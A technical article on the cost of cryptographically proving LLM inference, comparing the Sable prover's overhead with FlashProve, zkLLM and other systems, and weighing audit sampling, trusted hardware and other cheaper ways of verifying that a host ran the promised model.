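Multiplying two such elements in the ordinary way takes 16 multiplications of 31-bit numbers. Each element also takes up four times as much memory as a 31-bit number, so fixing the first variable of a sumcheck doubles the size of the table even though it halves the number of entries. Sable avoids this by applying the first two challenges together before it writes a new table, which keeps the table at its original size.

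Careful programming can reduce the work but not eliminate it. Each of the four numbers in an extension-field product is a sum of four smaller products, and that sum just fits in 64 bits. Solberg therefore reduces the sum modulo the prime only once, at the end, which raised the GPU's speed from 255 to 371 billion extension-field multiplications per second.

### A poor match for AI hardware

Modern GPUs have special units that multiply matrices of small numbers, usually 16 bits or fewer. While processing the prompt, Solberg's engine performs nearly 100 trillion 8-bit multiply-adds per second, about 265 times the number of extension-field multiplications the same GPU can do. The prover can't easily use the matrix units for these multiplications. It would have to split each 31-bit number into four 8-bit pieces, turning one multiplication into 16, and still reduce the result modulo the prime.

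Matrix products also reuse data far more than sumcheck rounds do. For a 4,096-token text, the GPU can use each weight in thousands of multiply-adds. In a sumcheck round, the prover reads each value, does a few operations on it and writes a result for the next round. The largest rounds in Sable's lookup trees use 83–88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic would hardly speed them up.

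Using fewer bits per number usually makes inference faster, but Yoon and colleagues found that it barely changes proving time. They timed DeepProve, the system by Gailly and colleagues, on GPT-2 Small with 16 tokens. Reducing the weights from 16 to 8 bits changed the average proving time from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds. Reducing the activations instead of the weights gave 106.3 seconds. An 8-bit number and a 16-bit number each take up one field element and need about the same number of lookups.

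Context length mattered much more. Going from 4 to 32 tokens increased the proving time from 73 to 126 seconds, while the number of intermediate values grew 8.4-fold. Much of the proving time at these short lengths therefore probably goes into work on the weights, which doesn't depend on context length.

If a host doubles its inference speed by using fewer bits and proving time stays the same, the overhead doubles. Using more bits can make values too large for the field. Solberg estimates that 12-bit queries and keys, which would make Sable's integer model more accurate, would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

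The size of a lookup table affects proving time much only when the table is large compared with the number of lookups. In another test with GPT-2 Small, Yoon and colleagues shrank two tables from 65,536 rows to 256 and saw almost no change. Enlarging each to 17 million rows increased the proving time from about 103 to 266 seconds, because the proof made only 0.8 million lookups and most of the work went into the tables. Sable's table is even larger, at 67 million rows, but the proof makes about 1,600 lookups for each row.

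### Running out of memory

The 330 GB of recorded values don't fit in memory, since Solberg's GPU has 96 GB and the host machine 214 GB, so Sable recomputes each layer from its stored input. An earlier version recomputed each layer two more times. Solberg removed those extra runs by combining claims about a layer while its values were still in memory, which cut proving time by 8% at 4,096 tokens and 12.5% at 16,384.

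Memory also limits how much text one proof can cover. Tests with four-layer proofs ran out of GPU memory on a single text of 32,000 tokens and on a batch of eight 4,096-token texts.

Provers that keep everything in memory reach their limits on much smaller models. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured zkGPT on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. The prover used 240 GB of memory for 64 tokens and 532 GB for 256.

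### Waiting for the next challenge

A sumcheck over a million entries takes 20 rounds, and halfway through only about a thousand entries are left. Most of a GPU's processors are then idle. The prover can't start the next round early, because the next challenge is a hash that includes the current round's message. Lookup trees need even more rounds, since each level has its own sumcheck. A tree with n levels takes n(n + 1)/2 rounds, or 300 for 24 levels.

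At 4,096 tokens, Solberg counts about 3,800 small rounds per layer. Each takes 12 to 18 microseconds however few entries it has, and most of that time goes into hashing the message and deriving the challenge. Over 64 layers they add up to 3 or 4 seconds. The GPU also sits idle while the host computer prepares its next task, which used to waste much more time. Several changes to the full 64-layer prover show how much each kind of delay mattered:

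| Change | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Record one layer's GPU tasks and replay them for similar layers | 133 → 106 s | 503 → 497 s |
| Recompute each layer fewer times | 108.2 → 99.3 s | 479.1 → 419.3 s |
| Move the remaining preparation of claims to the GPU | 99.3 → 97.0 s | 419.3 → 411.3 s |
| Derive challenges with fewer hash steps | 96.6 → 93.1 s | 410.9 → 404.9 s |

Replaying the tasks saved 20% on the short text and only 1% on the long one, where each task keeps the GPU busy for longer. (Other changes came between the first two, so the times don't follow on exactly.)

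Waiting for memory also slows proving on processors with many cores. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on 64 tokens with different numbers of threads. The proof took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads, 141.1 seconds with 64, and 147.7 seconds with 192. The threads spent much of their time waiting for data from main memory.

The zkComposer system splits the proof into independent parts. The prover runs the model and commits to the activations at the boundaries between parts. Each part has its own chain of challenges, so the prover can work on all the parts at once. Neighbouring parts share the commitment to the activations between them, which prevents a cheating prover from ending one part with certain values and starting the next with others.

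Split into one part for each of GPT-2's 12 layers, the proof took 30.6 seconds on 192 threads, 4.8 times faster than zkGPT. Limited to 16 threads, it used one per part and took 55.9 seconds, which was still faster than zkGPT. Those 12 threads used at most 671 thread-seconds, compared with 2,568 for zkGPT, so most of zkGPT's thread time was wasted.

Splitting the work into more parts does not always make proving faster. Dividing the text in two as well, for 24 parts in total, slowed the 64-token proof to 43.3 seconds. A prover with little memory can instead work on one part at a time. For 64 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 240 to 32 GB but nearly doubled the proving time compared with zkGPT.

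Sable would probably gain less from this approach on a single GPU, which is already busy most of the time. Splitting a proof across several GPUs could still produce it sooner without reducing the total GPU time much.

### Attention at 16,384 tokens

When a text becomes four times as long, most of the work grows fourfold, but the number of attention scores grows sixteenfold.

| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Growth |
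|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds with weights | 128 trillion | 511 trillion | 4-fold |
| Multiply-adds in attention | 5.5 trillion | 88 trillion | 16-fold |
| Softmax lookups | 22 billion | 346 billion | 16-fold |
| All other lookups | 86 billion | 374 billion | 4.4-fold |
| Inference time | 1.86 s | 9.60 s | 5.2-fold |
| Proving time | 92.5 s | 397.5 s | 4.3-fold |

At the longer length, attention accounts for only 15% of the multiply-adds, but softmax accounts for 48% of the lookups. Sable spends roughly 4.2 seconds proving each layer, including 1.25 seconds on the lookups and checks for softmax. At 65,536 tokens, softmax would account for about three quarters of all lookups.

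The total proving time grows only 4.3-fold because longer texts also use the GPU more efficiently and spread the work on the weights over more tokens. Comparing equal numbers of tokens removes most of this effect. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate 4,096-token texts together, and 57% longer to prove a single text of 16,384 tokens.

The overhead still falls from 50 to 41, because attention also slows down inference. So a longer text doesn't necessarily have a higher overhead, although its proof takes longer and needs more memory.

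### What better engineering could remove

In Solberg's profile, the GPU was idle for about 21% of the proving time at 4,096 tokens. Eliminating all of that idle time would reduce the proving time to about 73 seconds, or 39 times the inference time. Some of the busy time is also inefficient, because small rounds use only part of the GPU.

Before building the prover, Solberg estimated its speed by counting operations and multiplying by the time each takes on the hardware. Solberg assumed about 0.2 nanoseconds to commit to a value and up to 0.15 for a lookup. The estimated proving time was 37.7 seconds at 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds at 16,384, or about 20 and 26 times as long as inference. The predicted number of recorded values was within 5% of the actual number, but the proofs took 2.45 and 1.56 times as long as predicted, respectively.

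The estimate left out waiting time and some necessary work, and both contribute to this difference. For example, about half of the instructions in the softmax checks at 16,384 tokens are field additions, but the estimate counted mainly multiplications. An overhead of 20 is therefore an optimistic target for this protocol on this GPU.

Solberg's remaining ideas for faster sumchecks would save only a few percent each. Sable's basic routines are already competitive with SP1's GPU library. Sable encodes a set of columns in 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 10.2 for the library, but takes 1.50 milliseconds for a large product sumcheck, compared with 1.17 for the library.

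Reducing the overhead much further would require changing the protocol, the model or the hardware. Every rounding needs its own committed value and lookups, however efficient the prover's code is, and Sable's small field limits how much merging roundings can help. Models in which most layers attend only to recent tokens would need far fewer softmax lookups on long texts. A processor with faster 32-bit integer arithmetic and more memory bandwidth would also speed up proving, even if it ran the model no faster.

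The known lower bounds leave plenty of room for faster provers. Jo's result concerns the work per lookup and doesn't set a minimum number of lookups for a proof. The prover also has to read the weights and recorded values at least once, but this is a very weak bound.

Neither limit requires proving to take longer than inference. A host that saved every intermediate value while generating a reply would not have to run the model again, and with Thaler's protocol, proving a large matrix product took about 1% of the time needed to compute it. Getting close to that figure for a whole language model would require finding a similarly efficient way to prove the roundings and exponentials.

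## Measuring and comparing the overhead

Sable's overhead, the ratio of proving time to inference time, is about 5, 50 or 200, depending on which inference time is used. Figures for other systems vary in the same way, and several are reported without an inference time. Comparing the systems requires a common way of measuring overhead.

### A procedure for a fair figure

The overhead is the proving time divided by the time plain inference takes for the same tokens. A fair measurement follows these steps:

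1. Choose a text, state how many of its tokens belong to the prompt and how many to the reply, and time both proving and plain inference on it.
2. Run both on the same named hardware. If they use different numbers of GPUs, compare GPU-seconds.
3. For plain inference, use the fastest engine and number format that the host would otherwise serve, and state how busy it is.
4. Report one-time work separately. This includes committing to the weights, any setup, and compiling GPU programs.
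5. Report verification time, proof size and memory separately as well.
6. Give both the wait for a single proof and the throughput in batches.

The content of the text has little effect on proving time. When Solberg timed Sable on 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds with a random prompt and 92.3 seconds with a Wikipedia prompt. Sampling at temperature 1 added 304 lookups to 108 billion.

The load on the serving engine matters far more. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes results that the benchmarking organisation MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. The system generated 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at once and 804 when serving five. A prover of fixed speed would have about 61 times as much overhead measured against the first figure as against the second. Each user received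 replies more slowly at the higher load, at 32 tokens per second compared with 161.

One-time work can take longer than a proof. zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove a run of it. Sable's first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds because the GPU programs had to compile. Solberg leaves out this compilation and the first proof of each session, which took 103 seconds. He averages three later runs, which differed by 0.03 seconds. These exclusions are reasonable for a host that runs the prover all day, but not for somebody who wants one proof.

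### One proof against several baselines

Solberg gets the figure of 50 by comparing the 92.5-second proof with the 1.86 seconds Sable's own serving engine takes to read the prompt and generate 16 tokens. Solberg puts the factor at about 90 when the comparison is with SGLang, a widely used serving program, running the model in FP8.

The 16 generated tokens make up 0.4% of the text but take 30% of the time in Sable's engine and more than half in SGLang. An engine processes a whole prompt in one pass, but it generates tokens one at a time and loads all the weights from memory for each. Proving a prompt token takes about as long as proving a generated one. Longer replies therefore reduce the overhead, unless the engine batches many requests and loads the weights once per step for the whole batch.

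The table gives the overhead of a Sable proof relative to different baselines, calculated from Solberg's timings on one GPU. The last two columns are for a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply. Solberg did not time that proof, so those columns use an estimate of 104 seconds, which assumes that proving time is proportional to the length of the text.

| Serving engine | Prompt only | Prompt and 16 tokens | Prompt and 512 tokens, one request | Prompt and 512 tokens, 32 requests |
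|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's integer engine | 71 | 50 | 5 | 43 |
| BF16 in SGLang | 128 | 65 | 4 | 40 |
| FP8 in SGLang | 201 | 88 | 5 | 74 |

The low figures are correct for a machine that serves one person at a time. There, Sable's engine takes 37 milliseconds per generated token, so if about 2,500 of the 4,096 tokens belong to the reply, generating the text takes as long as proving it. The FP8 figures of 74 for this mix and about 200 for long prompts with very short replies are more relevant to commercial hosts, which serve many requests at once and often use 8-bit formats. Combining four 4,096-token texts in one proof takes 63 seconds per text, which would lower every figure in the table by about a third.

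The same caution applies to Solberg's lowest published figure, an overhead of 17 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The proof took 84.7 seconds, almost as long as for Qwen2.5-32B. The overhead is low because Sable's engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token, five times as long as for the dense model Qwen3-32B, which uses ten times as many weights per token. Solberg explains that the engine runs the experts through a routine designed for the prover, which is inefficient for one token at a time. The overhead rises to 41 if the proof time is compared only with the time taken to read the prompt, which was 2.06 seconds. That is still slow, since Sable's engine reads a prompt of the same length in 1.30 seconds with Qwen2.5-32B, which uses far more weights per token. With an engine that took full advantage of the smaller number of weights, the overhead would probably be in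 the hundreds.

### FlashProve's measurements

FlashProve's developers tested it on a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. The prover ran on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of main memory. Razzaq gives its throughput for three batch sizes, from which the times follow:

| Requests of 1,024 tokens | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | Time per request |
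|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The first two rows fit about 52 seconds of shared work per batch plus 7 seconds per request. This predicts 503 seconds for 64 requests, close to the actual time. Batches beyond 24 therefore gain little, and the developers warn that batches of 64 are unreliable on an 80 GB card. Clients also wait longer with batching, because a request proved alone takes about a minute, while a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, plus any time spent waiting for the batch to fill.

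Each proof is 18.78 MB. According to Pogorelec, checking one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so extra threads barely help. The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which averages 0.15 milliseconds per request over the roughly 16 million requests a commitment can serve. A client downloads 6.5 MB once per commitment.

For plain inference, the developers ran the model in FP8 on eight H100s with the serving program vLLM. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load they tested. The lower figure implies that vLLM processed about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU, or 64,000 on all eight. Using the whole machine's throughput without accounting for its eight GPUs would have given an overhead of 576. Proving a single request without batching would have an overhead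 of about 460 against the same baseline.

Song describes this baseline as the time vLLM takes to read the prompt. The comparable figure for Sable is the 201 in the table above, or 138 when each proof covers four texts, rather than the 50 that Solberg reports. FlashProve therefore has the lower overhead on this measure, even though it hides the weights.

Much of the difference comes from the speed of inference. Per token and per weight used, vLLM on the H100s took about twice as long as SGLang on Solberg's GPU. Mixtures of experts are harder to serve efficiently because the engine has to send tokens to different experts, which leaves fewer tokens for each. The slower baseline makes FlashProve's overhead look smaller, just as Sable's own engine makes Sable's overhead look smaller.

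### Earlier and competing systems

*The Cost of Intelligence*, published by the start-up Modulus Labs in 2023, was one of the first broad comparisons and is a source of the common belief that proving multiplies the work a thousandfold. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review of published figures, checked that number. Running a small network took about 0.008 seconds, and proving it with zkCNN's method took 0.6 seconds, or 75 times as long, but the text beside these figures puts the increase on the order of 1,000. Recomputing the paper's cost equations gives the same ratio of 75, but absolute times that differ by a factor of ten.

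For language models, early proofs took a long time even in absolute terms. When zkGPT's developers tested the general-purpose tool ZKML on 32 threads, it took 4,026 seconds to prove inference with the small model GPT-2. In their tests, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, and zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100 GPU. Solberg points out that they did not state the number of tokens, which is an important omission. When Sanjaya and colleagues later ran zkGPT on 64 tokens with 16 threads, it took 160.5 seconds.

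DeepProve's speed depends on text length in a similar way. Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Yoon and colleagues tested much shorter texts, and their results work out to about 3 tokens per minute for 4-token texts and 15 for 32-token texts. Different hardware may account for part of the gap between the two studies.

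The compiler zkPyTorch (2025) turns models written in the PyTorch library into proofs. Its developers report 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. Polyhedra, the company behind the underlying prover, gives the same time for Llama 3.1. noze notes that the zkPyTorch paper describes no experimental setup. Without a proof, one core would need roughly a second per token to read the 16 GB of weights from memory, so proving a single token might take around 150 times as long as generating it.

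*NanoZK* proves each layer separately, and its results come mostly from parts of very small models. According to noze, proving one MLP takes about 6.3 seconds, or 43 seconds including setup, and checking the proof takes 22 milliseconds. The time for attention grows almost with the square of the width, from 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 to 184 seconds at 256. If that trend continued to a width of 5,120, that of Qwen2.5-32B, one attention step would take about 16 hours. The system's developers project 68 seconds for a whole layer of width 768 on a GPU, but they measured complete layers only up to a width of 128.

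In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported speeds for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 of 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. Sable reaches 41 and 65 tokens per second on texts of similar length with a model of similar size, but on a different GPU. Attestable's proofs are far smaller, at 4 to 8 MiB, and take less than a second to check. The company calls these alpha results. As noze observes, Attestable had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, and nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than the timings of Sable and FlashProve, whose code is public.

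VerfCNN has the lowest reported overhead. It proves inference for the image-recognition network VGG-16 in 12.6 seconds, which Qu and colleagues report is 10 times as long as plain inference on a CPU, compared with more than 1,000 times for general-purpose systems. Plain inference must then have taken about 1.26 seconds. That is plausible for full-sized photographs on one core, but zkCNN's developers had used a version of VGG-16 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which needs only about 0.3 billion multiply-adds. If VerfCNN used the same version, an optimized program on one core would finish plain inference in well under a tenth of a second, and the overhead would be more than 100 times. The figure of 10 is therefore a result for one network and one CPU baseline, and is weak evidence of the overhead for language models on GPUs.

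In the following table, a dash means the sources used here contain no figure. The overhead for zkLLM is an estimate, explained below.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification | Overhead | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | – | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 7.8 KB | 12.1 s | – | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | under 200 KB | – | about 2,400 | Yes |
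| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | – | CPU, 16 cores | 21.8 s | 101 KB | 0.35 s | – | With added masking |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3 8B | 1 | CPU, 1 core | 150 s | – | – | – | – |
| VerfCNN (2025) | VGG-16 | 1 image | CPU | 12.6 s | – | – | 10 | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | One MLP | – | – | 6.3 s | – | 0.02 s | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | – | Yes |
| Attestable (Aug 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 16,000 | H100 | about 300 s | 4–8 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s | – | Yes, according to the company |
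| FlashProve (Nov 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 221 s | 18.8 MB each | 17–21 s | 72–94 | Yes |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 50 (FP8: about 90) | No |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | 41 | No |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | 17 | No |

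The table omits FlashProve-Next because it proves only random samples of a run, so dividing its GPU time by the time for full inference would compare different amounts of work. Song reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the 8 MiB proof takes 10 milliseconds to check.

More than half of Sable's 4,096-token proof (76 MiB) consists of the symbols that the random checks reveal in its 32,600 columns. When the text is four times as long, the proof is only 2.6 times as large and takes only 2.1 times as long to check.

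Checking Sable's proof takes 18.8 seconds on a single processor core, ten times as long as running the model on the GPU. The two times are not directly comparable, because the client needs neither a GPU nor the weights to check the proof, but verification would still take time even with a fast prover. Only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds are spent in compiled code, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

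### Time per parameter and token

Since models and texts differ in size, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters (weights) and the number of tokens. For zkLLM's largest run, this gives

803 s / (13 × 10⁹ × 2,048) = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ s,

or 30 picoseconds per parameter and token. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. For a mixture of experts, the calculation counts only the parameters that each token uses.

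| Run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 0.56 |
| FlashProve, single request | 16.2 billion | 1,024 | 3.6 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | 0.48 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 0.75 |
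| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | 6.27 |

By this measure, FlashProve is 54 times faster than zkLLM, and Sable is 40 to 64 times faster on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 that ran zkLLM, and they run at a higher clock speed. Dividing by 3.5 to adjust for the extra cores still leaves Sable 11 to 18 times faster, so better proof systems and software probably account for most of the improvement.

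FlashProve's figure of 0.56 is close to Sable's 0.48–0.75, but a default FlashProve proof certifies only one generated token. At 9.3 seconds per proof in a batch of 24, certifying a 500-token reply one token at a time would take about 78 minutes of GPU time. Sable can prove a 500-token reply to a 3,500-token prompt in about a minute and a half.

The figures for FlashProve and zkLLM include the work of hiding the weights, and Sable's do not. But Sable fixes every rounding exactly, while zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions.

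Text length and batching affect the result even within one system. Sable's figure is 0.48 for four texts of 4,096 tokens but 0.75 for one of 16,384, where attention is more of the work. FlashProve's windows of 1,024 tokens keep attention's share of the work small, but its best figure depends on batching, and a single request takes more than six times as long per token.

The time per parameter depends heavily on which parameters are counted. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable takes 6.27 picoseconds per parameter used. Counting all 30.5 billion parameters instead gives 0.68, about nine times less and almost the same as for the dense Qwen2.5-32B. Neither choice is quite right, since the proof has to open the commitment to all the weights but handles only the selected experts for each token. Counting all 400 billion parameters would lower FlashProve's figure from 0.56 to 0.02.

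Very small models also score badly on this measure, because they have many roundings and activations for each weight. Short texts raise the figure too, because they spread the fixed work over few tokens. DeepProve's rate for GPT-2 works out at about 2,800 picoseconds, thousands of times Sable's, but DeepProve is not necessarily less efficient by that factor. The measure is most useful for comparing dense models of similar size on texts of similar length.

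### Whether proving is still thousands of times slower

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still describes proving as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, based on zkLLM's 2024 results. That description was fair for zkLLM. Processing 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model takes about 53 trillion arithmetic operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at half that rate it would need about 0.34 seconds. zkLLM's proof took 803 seconds, roughly 2,400 times as long.

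zkLLM's overhead factor depends on the baseline. Generating the 2,048 tokens one at a time would have taken the A100 at least 34 seconds, because it has to read 26 GB of weights for each token at about 1.5 TB per second. Relative to that time, the overhead factor was less than 24.

The same 16-bit, prompt-only comparison gives Sable an overhead of 128, nearly 20 times lower than zkLLM's two years earlier. Compared with FP8 inference, which hosts are more likely to use now, FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94. Sable's is about 200, or about 90 with 16 generated tokens. Faster inference raises the overhead even when provers do not change, so the overhead has fallen more slowly than proving time.

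The best large-model systems therefore now usually have an overhead of 40 to 200 times on a busy server, rather than thousands. Many general-purpose tools still have an overhead in the thousands. ZKML, for example, needed more than an hour to prove an inference of GPT-2, which an ordinary processor can run on a short text in well under a second.

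## Deciding when to pay for a proof

At a GPU price of $2.50 an hour, Solberg calculates that a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and 28 cents for a 16,384-token one. Running the model on the shorter request takes 1.86 seconds on the same GPU and costs about 0.13 cents, so the proof costs about 50 times as much as the computation it verifies.

A proof is a bad deal for a client who worries only about being overcharged, because a host that replaced the model with something free would save only 0.13 cents. The proof is worth buying when a false reply does other damage. If a client believes one reply in 1,000 is false, proving every reply makes sense only if false replies cause an average loss of at least $64 each. Only losses caused by the substitution count, since the right model can also give wrong answers.

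The client also has to download and check the proof. Downloading 134.8 MiB takes about 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and checking takes another 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Storing the proofs for 1,000 such requests would take 141 GB. Solberg considers it impractical to return a proof of this size with every response. A hostile host could waste a client's time with bad proofs. Sable's verifier checks the commitments and hash puzzles early, so most malformed proofs fail quickly, but a proof that is wrong only at the last random position takes as long to check as a valid one.

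Proving four texts together lowers the price to 4.4 cents each. But the four prompts must be the same length, as must the four replies, and all four texts must share one nonce and one decoding policy. Ordinary requests rarely meet these conditions.

### Proving after the reply

The client doesn't have to wait for the proof before reading the reply. The host can answer immediately and make the proof seconds, minutes or days later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". A host using Sable only needs to store the statement, because rerunning the integer model reproduces every other value. It can then make the proof at night, when its GPUs would otherwise be idle. According to Razzaq, FlashProve also proves requests in batches after the host has answered them.

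South and colleagues point out that a late proof gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It shows that the host has a model with the committed weights and that this model gives the reply, but not that the host used it when the client asked. This hardly matters for Sable, since the client still has exactly the reply the committed model would have given.

The delay before the proof arrives matters more if the client acts on the reply. A client that discovers a false reply an hour later can demand a refund or change hosts, but it can't recover money it has already sent to the wrong account. The client should wait for the proof before taking an irreversible step.

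### Proving a random sample

If proofs can come later, the client can also ask for only some of them. When a proof takes 70 times as much computing as the inference, proving 1% of requests adds 70% to the host's computing, and proving 0.1% adds 7%.

Suppose that 1% of replies are false and the client audits each reply with probability 1%. Each request then exposes the host with probability 1/10,000. Over 50,000 requests, the probability of finding at least one false reply is

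1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%.

This takes about 500 audits. They would cost $32 with Sable, compared with $3,200 for proving everything. The client would download 71 GB and use 2.6 hours of processor time for checking.

For a given share of false replies, the chance of catching a cheating host depends on the number of audits, not the percentage of replies audited. To have a 99.3% chance, the client needs about five divided by the share of false replies, which is 500 audits if 1% are false and 5,000 if 0.1% are. A very busy service can therefore audit a tiny fraction of its traffic. A client that audits 1% of only 500 requests would make about five audits and have a 5% chance of catching a host that gives false replies 1% of the time. Audits by other clients don't help if the host cheats only this one. Sampling is also weak protection against a single false reply aimed at an important decision,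 because a 1% audit would miss it 99% of the time.

The host must commit to its replies before it learns which ones the client will audit. Otherwise it could run the right model for the audited requests and a cheaper one for the rest. A client that picks its own audits already has the replies, but the host should still sign each one together with the prompt and the other public fields, so that neither side can alter the record later. An outside auditor doesn't have the replies, so the host could put each day's requests and replies in a Merkle tree and publish the root hash before the auditor chooses at random which ones to check. Clients would have to check that the tree contains the replies they received, because a host could log the right model's replies and send out different ones.

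If the host can't produce a proof, the audit has to count as failed, as South and colleagues propose. An honest host can accept this rule only if it serves the integer model for every request, including the 99% that nobody audits. With 32 requests at a time on Solberg's GPU, an FP8 engine generated 365.7 tokens per second, including the time to read the prompts, and Sable's engine generated 212.9. Switching to the integer model would therefore take 72% more GPU time, about as much as the audits themselves, and the replies would be slightly worse. Better GPU programs could reduce the extra time.

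A small penalty is enough to deter a host that cheats only to save money. If the host saves 0.13 cents per false reply and the client audits 1% of replies, a penalty of more than 13 cents per false reply caught makes cheating unprofitable. Clients also need an incentive, since they may have to pay for audits that find nothing. South and colleagues suggest rewarding the client with c/p when the host fails an audit, where c is the cost of a proof and p is the probability of an audit. But if the client pays only for the audits it makes, its break-even reward depends on the share of audited replies that are false. If that share is 1%, the client needs a reward of $6.40 to break even.

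### Cheaper kinds of evidence

Other methods require much less computing, but the client has to trust more people or accept a weaker guarantee. NVIDIA, which sells trusted hardware, reports its own measurements in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking random paths through the network. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* adds checks to systems that already hide the prompt from the host.

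| Method | What the client has to trust | Extra cost | What a passed check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proofs for 1% of replies | Cryptography, the verifier's code and the source of the commitment | 70% more computing at 70 times overhead | The audited replies are exactly right |
| Trusted hardware | The chip makers, and that nobody has physically attacked the machine | 1.0–7.5% of throughput | Approved software started on a genuine chip |
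| Rerunning the request | Whoever reruns it, who needs the weights | Up to one more run per checked reply | The reply matches, if the computation is repeatable |
| Refereed delegation | That at least one of two hosts is honest | A second run of every request | The accepted reply is right |
| Activation fingerprints (*TOPLOC*) | Whoever recomputes the activations, who needs the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one more run per check | The activations are close to the right model's |
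| Random paths | A statistical assumption about neural networks | Milliseconds per proof | The host did not use a very different model |
| Checks inside private inference | The privacy method, and whoever prepared the reference answers | About 3% for a 100-token prompt, on top of private inference | The right model processed a few hidden test tokens |

Trusted hardware relies on a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into each GPU. When a machine starts, the GPU and the main processor sign a report on their hardware and software, and a verification service compares it with known good values. The machine receives secrets, such as the model's decryption key, only after this check. The check happens only at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. NVIDIA measured the loss of throughput on a model with 397 billion weights while it served between 4 and 256 requests at a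 time.

Trusted hardware, however, protects better against a careless host or a remote intruder than against a determined host with a laboratory. The host owns the machine and has long, unsupervised access to it, and according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's threat model for its H100 GPU excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Rerunning the request is an especially strong alternative to a Sable proof because the weights are public and the results are repeatable. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run the integer model once over a 4,096-token text in about 1.3 seconds, for 0.09 cents, and check whether the reply matches exactly. Making the proof costs about 70 times as much. A Sable proof makes sense when dozens of people want to check the same reply, or when a client has no GPU and doesn't trust anyone who could rent it one.

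In refereed delegation, two hosts run the same request. If their replies differ, a referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through the computation. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. Each question halves the disputed part, so the referee needs about 30 questions to find one disputed step in a computation of a billion steps. It then recomputes that step. The method fails if the hosts collude. Anchuri and colleagues also give a protocol of this kind for neural networks.

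In Anchuri and colleagues' main method, the host commits to every activation in the run. The verifier picks a random output of the network and checks it against the activations and weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those activations at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. Checking unconnected points at random worked badly, because a substituted model's activations tended to differ from the right ones only in the late layers. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, checking these paths exposed models with very different behaviour, and three ways of forging the activations failed.

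These tests don't rule out a better forgery, whereas the soundness bound of a full proof covers every efficient cheating strategy. The guarantee applies only to substitute models that behave substantially differently from the right one, so a lightly compressed copy might pass. The method is not zero-knowledge, because the host shows the verifier the values along each path.

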